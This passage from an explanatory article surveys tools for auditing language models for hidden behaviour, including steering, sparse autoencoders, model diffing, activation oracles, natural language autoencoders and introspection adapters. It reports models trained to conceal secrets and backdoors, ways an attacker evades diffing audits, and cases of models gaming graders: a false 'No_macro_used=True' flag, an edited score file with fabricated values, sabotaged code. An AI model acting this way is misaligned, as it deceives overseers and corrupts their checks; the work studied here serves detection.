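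*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a simpler version, activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs should cancel out more of what is peculiar to each prompt. An auditor who doesn't suspect Halden can contrast honest answers with dishonest ones instead, and hope that steering towards honesty weakens the model's denial. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent such a vector and another derived from openings that had led models to confess. For every message, the agent saw both the normal answer and the steered one. Cywiński and colleagues used a cruder method, adding random noise to the activations in the hope of disrupting whatever the model had learned about concealment.

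Steering works better for some behaviours than others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how well it works by the slope of the model's preference for one answer over another as the steering strength increases step by step. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks at why some vectors fail. The activations of the two classes overlapped considerably along the line between their averages, although a linear classifier could separate them fairly well. So a direction that identifies a behaviour may not be a good one for producing it.

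Successful steering can also be misleading, because a large enough push towards "Halden" would probably make any model mention the chain, even one with no preference for it. Deleting a direction during normal operation, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

### Breaking an activation into features

Individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to one concept. The same number may be high for texts about hotels and for texts about chemistry. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

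f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f lists the strength of each feature. The function σ switches most features off, often by replacing negative values with zero. The loss L has one term for the reconstruction error and another for the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the activation is (2.4, 1.8), and the autoencoder has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It could reconstruct the activation exactly with the first two, at strengths 2.4 and 1.8, or with the third alone, at strength 3. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.42 for the pair and 0.30 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a description that uses few features matches a concept, such as family hotels.

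The autoencoder gives each feature a number, and somebody has to work out which concept it represents by looking at the texts that activate it. In the model that concealed the word "smile", for example, feature number 9936 was strongly active across several tokens of an answer that never contained the word. Researchers now usually ask a language model to interpret the features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes pipelines that write an explanation from the texts where a feature is most active, then test whether the explanation predicts the feature's activity on held-out texts. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Claude 4.1 Opus wrote the explanations. Where one suggested a difference in behaviour between two models, the researchers steered with the feature to see whether the feature caused the behaviour. Activation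 oracles and natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences instead of using a list of features.

Even with better explanations, the auditor never sees what the reconstruction leaves out, and an autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for an unusual habit. An auditor can also miss a feature because no prompt activates it. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded features at one layer on 50 generic prompts and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. If none of the prompts had mentioned a family holiday, a feature linking children to Halden might never have been active. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little in the AuditBench tests. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) left them out of its main results because they gave so little valid signal.

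### Subtracting the base model

If an auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, she can look only at what fine-tuning changed. She runs both models on the same text, subtracts one activation from the other at each layer and token, and averages over many texts:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

Most of what the two models have in common cancels out. If the differences at three tokens are (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3), the average is (0.5, 0.3). With the three-token vocabulary from before, the logit lens turns this average into scores of 0.8 for "Halden", 0.5 for "hotel" and 0.1 for "No".

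Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the differences between a model's activations before and after finetuning can reveal what it was trained on, even when it processes text unrelated to that training. They averaged the differences at the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 random documents, then decoded the average into words and also used it as a steering vector. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the averaged difference to its activations, it wrote about cat coffee for cat lovers.

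The researchers tested 33 models with planted behaviours or false beliefs. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded words and steered answers and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while an agent with 50 prompts but none of that material identified it for 39%. The advantage was larger for details, where the first agent earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models and the second for 1%. The trace also remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version that preceded any chat training, which may be the only earlier version an outside auditor can obtain.

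To test whether the difference affected the models' predictions, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lay along δ with the base model's value. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time.

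This explanation limits how far the result applies to ordinary models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data shrank the trace, and when there was as much unrelated text as original text, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. A behaviour that a model picks up from a few examples scattered through a varied dataset, as may have happened with ChatGPT's goblins, could be much harder to find than a planted one.

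### Do the traces survive more realistic training?

Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern by giving small models one of three harmless oddities: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same oddity showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they altered part of the developer's original post-training data instead of adding a separate round of training afterwards.

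The models behaved alike, but how easily the tools revealed the oddity depended strongly on the training method. The realistic versions were often harder to interpret, and models that had learned the oddity by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. No other training method was consistently easy or hard across behaviours and tools. The models had only about one billion weights, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems. Even so, they make it risky to assume that a tool that works on one planted behaviour will work on a natural one.

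*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem of diluted traces by subtracting the two models' final logits instead of their activations. For each position in about 1,000 ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. It found more relevant words than activation differencing did at every level of dilution tested, including when the training data had twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

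They also applied it to a model that had been trained to hide 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. The list contained words, such as "chocolate", related to at least a third of the beliefs. Words for colours appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual, and pointed to a habit specific to Spanish answers, so the choice of text still affects coverage. The researchers could match words to beliefs because they already knew the beliefs. An auditor who saw only "population" on the list would still have to discover that the model tends to add a country's population in brackets.

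This method needs only the scores for possible next tokens, so an auditor could use it with grey-box access to both models. That weakens the case for reading activations, at least when a comparison model is available.

### A language model as the baseline

An even simpler comparison uses only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In their baseline, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The competing method passed the same answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

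The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the baseline described differences in more abstract terms. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to produce more tables, the baseline reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A manual count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kempf and colleagues consider the methods complementary, with the autoencoder suited to details such as particular tokens and the baseline to broader changes such as tone.

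The finding is a reason to compare any elaborate tool with a language model that only reads the answers. It doesn't show that activations are useless, because neither method looked at the activations of the models being compared. Both methods also failed on a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts, and Kempf and colleagues think access to its internals might have revealed it.

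### Behaviour built to leave no trace

Someone who deliberately inserts a behaviour can train the model to defeat a comparison with its base model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a trigger in the prompt. On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. They then penalised the model during training whenever its predictions on prompts without the trigger moved away from the base model's. The words that revealed the backdoor dropped far down the lists produced by both output and activation comparisons, because both methods depend on the backdoor leaving a trace when the model processes ordinary text.

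Subtracting the weights avoids this problem because it requires no text. The researchers calculated the directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's weights most and decoded them with an improved Jacobian lens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten. But an attacker can evade this method too by reordering the units inside the network, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but means the subtraction compares weights that no longer correspond. Comparing outputs or activations still worked after the reordering, but no single method withstood both evasions.

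Using these rankings also requires knowing which word to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognise it during fine-tuning. An auditor with only the base model for comparison could easily have mistaken the control for a backdoored model.

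## Translating activations into text

Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders give the auditor words, scores or numbered features, and she has to work out what they mean together. If a lens shows "Halden", "children" and "hotel" inside the travel assistant, the model may be linking the chain to families or just processing a message that mentions all three. Two newer tools, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, use a language model to turn activations into sentences.

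### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to interpret. The auditor records activations while the target model processes some text. She then writes a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each recorded activation. Early in the oracle's network, a program adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

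h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the program adds (6, 8). The auditor might then ask which hotel chain the assistant prefers, and the oracle generates an answer in ordinary English.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant was meant to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. The correct answers all come from the text. But nobody has correct answers about what models represent but don't disclose, so an oracle that has only learned about visible text has to generalise to hidden behaviour.

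The oracles recovered some of what models had been trained to hide, even though they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to conceal a word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The gain was smaller on the coded instructions, 59% against 52%. Questioning the model from outside still worked better for one of the three kinds of secret.

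Oracles also often give wrong answers, and because they were not trained to express uncertainty, these can look as confident as the right ones. The question may also suggest an answer. For example, an auditor who asks whether the travel assistant favours Halden gives the oracle a plausible reply before it processes any activation.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs neither a question nor a set of correct answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training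 reduces the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's explanation, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and AR(z) is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the average squared reconstruction error and V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. If L is 0.08 and V is 0.4, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

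An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude to summarize what a language model would need to represent there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to turn them back into activations. After the warm start, the variance explained was typically between 0.3 and 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what the target is computing, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

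The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. The reward is the negative squared error of the estimate. If "a parent is planning a holiday" leads to an error of 0.08 and "a text about hotels" leads to 0.30, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from whatever the verbalizer writes, and a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting behaviour. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

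Training and running an NLA take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor with a long transcript has to choose which parts to examine.

### Why a good reconstruction does not make the text true

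The loss compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, and doesn't check whether the explanation matches what the target model is doing. Suppose the verbalizer writes, "A parent asks about Lisbon, and the assistant will name Halden because the chain pays commission." The reconstructor might recover the activation from the mentions of the parent, Lisbon and Halden alone, so the claim about commission could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

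The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. But a paraphrase of a false claim is still false, so this test doesn't show whether the explanations are true. The same problem applies to the check in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which also scores explanations with an independent reconstructor.

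*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one published NLA by using its reconstructor to choose between competing explanations. The reconstructor chose the correct explanation over explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but chose it over a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The false claims concerned the content of the conversation, which an auditor could check by reading it. The experiment did not cover claims about the model's plans, which would be harder to verify.

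Longer training may not help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the small model Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble auditing. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became less informative about when a passage was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace details that help an auditor with details that help the reconstructor. A high fraction of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how useful an NLA will be in an audit.

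### Separating true claims from invented ones

Researchers call the invented claims confabulations. One explanation attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller model to check the claims in many explanations against the original texts, and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the dynasty but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

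They therefore advise auditors to trust themes more than details. They also give more weight to a claim that recurs across several tokens, because claims repeated in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A third check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

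All of this evidence concerns claims about the input text, which an auditor can already read. She needs an NLA for claims about motives and plans, and she has nothing to check those claims against. Recurrence may also be less reassuring for them, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the verbalizer could make the same mistake at each one.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by using a judge model, which rewarded accurate claims and penalised inaccurate ones, in the last 50 training steps. Accuracy improved substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the explanations became vague. For a notice about Korean language courses at Cornell, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the NLA trained with the judge throughout mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. The judge also ignored claims about the model's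 inner state because it could not check them, so this training did not directly reward the verbalizer for accuracy about motives.

### Three audit findings and their independent checks

Anthropic's researchers use the explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. They used NLAs this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, including to look for cases where the models were aware of being evaluated but did not say so.

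The first case concerns the early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One conversation ended with a reply in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model replied in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

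This suggested that the model was trying to infer the user's native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This check is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on interpreting activations, although retraining the model without those examples would test the cause more directly.

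In the second case, testers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's result. The explanations suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

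To check this account, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for 92 from the tool's result. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but not necessarily the conclusion about deception. In a similar case, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned its wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A word like "hiding" can therefore reflect the model's instructions as well as its intentions.

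The third case comes from the training of Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a programming task without macros, which are reusable pieces of code. It used a macro anyway and added a variable that read "No_macro_used=True". The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output did not mention a grader. The code shows that the variable is false, but the motive is harder to establish.

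The researchers tested whether explanations about grading can capture something that affects behaviour, but they did so in a toy example with Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation of one token and ran both versions through the reconstructor, which gave a steering vector:

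Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

Adding Δ to the model's activation at that token, at a suitable strength, produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than simply promoting a particular answer.

This is still weaker support than the training data provided in the language case. The experiment used a different model and a steering vector that came from the NLA itself, and it was so sensitive to its settings that it apparently didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

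### Finding a planted motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in a complete audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that puts chocolate into recipes. Part of its training text described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to establish that the model had learned about these biases as a known phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate.

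The results depended on which tools and training data the agent had:

| Access to training data | Result with NLAs | Result without NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of attempts | Success in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools |
| All training stages | Higher success rate than without NLAs | Lower success rate than with NLAs |
| Pre-training text only | No benefit from NLAs | Searching the text worked well by itself |

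In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the response included chocolate, and applied the NLA to that response. Some of the NLA's explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as the preference for chocolate, but not what connected them. NLAs could therefore help an auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data, although the agent failed in at least 85% of attempts even with an NLA.

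The last row of the table is easy to explain, because the pre-training text contained the invented study and agents that searched it for "reward model" found the study almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected to find the cause. The NLAs were almost a distraction from the simpler search, and they did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the agents discovered.

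Two choices by the researchers may have helped the NLAs. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work suggested the model represented reward model bias. The text from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules had undervalued it. They checked the new rules against their own assessments of 22 reports before scoring the full set.

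### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders also help to explain natural behaviour. The researchers looked for unexpected answers to real users' prompts, then changed the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

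They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit either. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's explanations explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect behaviour.

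An auditor who can query the target doesn't need to make such predictions, because she can change the prompt and see what happens. The test also did not require the tools to find a secret. Even so, the result adds to the doubts about whether planted behaviour is a good test of auditing tools.

Bazzani and Mossing had a more encouraging result with behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and selected the cases where it invented the missing information without saying so. The NLA's explanations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without invented information, only about 1% of explanations raised a false alarm. Averaging the activations across the invented passage made the signal clearer and would also reduce the work of examining long transcripts. On models that concealed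 a secret word, however, averaging made the word harder to find, because the clue was concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn.

In another of their tests, Qwen3-8B had to identify a writer's native language, age group or historical period. It was usually more accurate with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. But Opus 4.8 did much better with the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the explanations for this kind of task.

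### What a model can put into words

Verbalizers can describe only what a language model can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this may exclude some information, such as a backdoor's trigger. Gurnee and colleagues' work on the Jacobian lens offers some evidence about where the limit might be. They argue that models have a small set of representations available for reports and multi-step reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can consciously report.

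Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment with a passage in Spanish. The researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" in the model's activations with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, using information about the language that did not depend on the replaced direction.

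Anthropic has also used the lens in audits. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it wrote the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible, but the researchers inferred that intention from the context, since the lens shows only the word.

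Comparison with an unmodified model makes this kind of evidence easier to interpret. Anthropic applied the lens to a model whose training had led it to write subtly sabotaged code. As the model began answering an ordinary programming request, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar for the unmodified model. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, has independently replicated some of the workspace findings on an open-weight model.

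## Fine-tuning a copy of the model so that it discloses what it learned

Besides questioning a model or decoding its activations, an auditor can train a copy of it further until the copy states or displays its hidden behaviour, leaving the original unchanged. If this worked on the travel assistant, the copy would answer the question about favourite chains with "I recommend Halden Hotels to people travelling with children."

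The approach assumes that a model has usable information about its own tendencies even when its answers don't contain it. Betley and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. Models trained only on examples of a behaviour could sometimes describe it. Their descriptions were unreliable, though, and a model that has learned to deny a behaviour is even less likely to describe it.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) imagine a "truth serum for AIs" that would reliably make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. The best techniques they tested on lying models involved prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. General honesty training may not help with a habit the model cannot describe, so several newer methods directly train models to disclose what they learned.

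### One adapter for many models

In April 2026 Shenoy, Yang and colleagues introduced such a method in *Introspection Adapters*. They started from one model, M, usually the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and trained 682 variants of it in eight categories. Each variant has a small adapter, Δᵢ, that gives it one main behaviour. One variant mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another downplays fire risks.

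For each variant, the researchers prepared general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and correct answers in the first person. A second adapter, A, then learns to produce the right answer in every variant. At each step, the training program picks several variants, adds A to each one, and adjusts A to reduce this loss:

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

Here x is a question, y is the correct description of variant i's behaviour, and p is the probability of that description when the model has both adapters. M and Δᵢ stay fixed. If y had two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss would be −log 0.4, or 0.92. Raising both probabilities to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.21.

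The same A has to produce different descriptions for hundreds of variants, so its output must depend on what Δᵢ changed. With only one variant, A could learn to recite a single sentence. The researchers also removed some superficial clues, for example by rewriting answers that openly mentioned the rule the variant was following.

A refinement stage then trains A against false reports. The researchers held back 10% of the behaviours, had those variants describe themselves with A attached, and used a judge model to score each description for accuracy from 1 to 10. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with others that scored at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has this standard loss:

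L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(p_A(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p_A(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻))])

The better description is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. The reference probabilities p_ref come from the adapter before refinement, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of refinement, the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

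### What the introspection adapter disclosed

With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once, and an investigator agent using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. The first figure is lenient because an auditor would also receive wrong descriptions and would not know which to believe.

The adapter also worked on some models very different from those it was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might miss this attack, because the training data looks harmless or is encrypted. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the loss of refusals at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would have learned about the behaviour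 but not how to trigger it.

Another test used a Llama version of the model that exploits 52 supposed biases of reward models. Over 100 questions, the model disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and only two without it. But its answers never included the underlying objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new behaviours from the same categories as the training set, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters (weights) to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training also helped on familiar kinds of behaviour, but much less on unfamiliar ones. Increasing the number of training categories from one to five raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on AuditBench from 1.9% to only 10.0%, and adding more categories did not improve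 it.

Normally the adapter describes what fine-tuning added to M, but a developer may be more worried about something M learned in its original training. To test whether the adapter can report this, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as M, one that praises Anthropic's researchers and one that hardcodes answers to impossible programming tests. They trained an adapter on variants of each without rewarding it for reporting the original behaviour. It reported that behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when they added the same behaviours to M after training the adapter. The lower rates are still above the 0% from questioning the models directly, but the higher rates for added behaviours suggest that the adapter is much better at reporting recent changes.

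### A separate adapter for each model

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found that the general adapter's success was hard to predict. On every test prompt, the adapter correctly described a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, but it never described a similar model that switches to French entirely. Training the first behaviour with different settings reduced the adapter's success rate on it from 100% to 10%.

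Their alternative, SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), trains a new reporting adapter for every target model. The auditor needs the model's fine-tuning data as well as its weights. She runs up to 500 training prompts and an equal number of ordinary prompts through the target, and records the activations just before it begins to answer. The difference between the two averages gives a behaviour direction, v. Training then keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself:

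L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

L_A = average of max(0, η − cos(h, v))

L_S = average of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

L_CE is the usual next-token loss on the answers to those questions, and it keeps the model from refusing or drifting into another language. In L_A, h is the activation at one layer while the model answers, and the cosine measures how closely h points along v. The researchers set the target η to 0.2, so a cosine of 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.15, and a cosine above 0.2 adds none.

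L_A alone could make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French. L_S counteracts this with a threshold τ for each layer and a direction s that separates English descriptions of a style from answers written in that style. The weights λ_A and λ_S balance the terms. Removing any of the three terms made the self-reports collapse.

The researchers tested both adapters on seven models with planted behaviours and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. SAR averaged a 66% hit rate, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter did better on some models, including one that had learned to name former German cities and began to volunteer nationalist history.

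An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could simply read it, but SAR is most useful when the model has learned something broader than its examples. One model trained only on false trivia answers, such as Paris for the capital of Latvia, also gave false answers to other direct questions under certain system prompts. A judge model classified 420 of SAR's 500 answers about this model as describing the general tendency, and none of the introspection adapter's. But independent raters who checked a sample across the tests accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had called broad. All the models had learned their behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, so SAR may not work as well on behaviour learned through reinforcement learning.

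### Transferring the behaviour without the secrecy

Both kinds of adapter are trained to make a model describe itself. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) try to obtain disclosure without training for it in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. If the student picks up the teacher's hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it, an auditor can question the student to learn something about the teacher.

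This relies on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that appears unrelated to it, like the model that learned to prefer cats from number sequences. Prasanna and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used AuditBench models as teachers and collected their answers to ordinary chat questions. The student was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model from which the teachers had been fine-tuned. It learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, which carry more information than the chosen words alone.

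The researchers then asked each student 50 questions about itself, four times each, under system prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees. A confession is an answer that acknowledges the hidden behaviour. Because some students confessed less often late in training, the table gives the student's highest rate at any point, averaged over 14 behaviours:

| Teacher, student and system prompt | Teacher's confession rate | Student's confession rate |
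|---|---|---|
| Main setup, identity prompt only | 4% | 16% |
| Main setup, honesty prompt | 7% | 40% |
| Main setup, direct-question prompt | 22% | 65% |
| Student with 8 billion weights, direct-question prompt | 22% | 18% |
| Teachers with stronger secrecy training, direct-question prompt | 0.3% | 7% |

The rise and fall fits the idea that the student learns the behaviour first and the secrecy later. The extra confessions also helped an auditor identify the behaviour. A language model that was given three random replies but not the answer identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of cases for students and 38% for teachers.

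The student might have inferred the behaviour from visible examples. To test this, the researchers removed every answer that displayed the behaviour and trained the student on the remaining text. Confession rates did not change significantly. One teacher becomes much more cheerful during a conversation. Single answers cannot show this change, yet the teacher's students confessed to it more than 80% of the time.

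The last two rows of the table suggest that a student needs the same underlying model as its teacher, which limits how widely the method applies. Prasanna and colleagues therefore suggest distilling a commercial model into the developer's own version of it from before reinforcement learning, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

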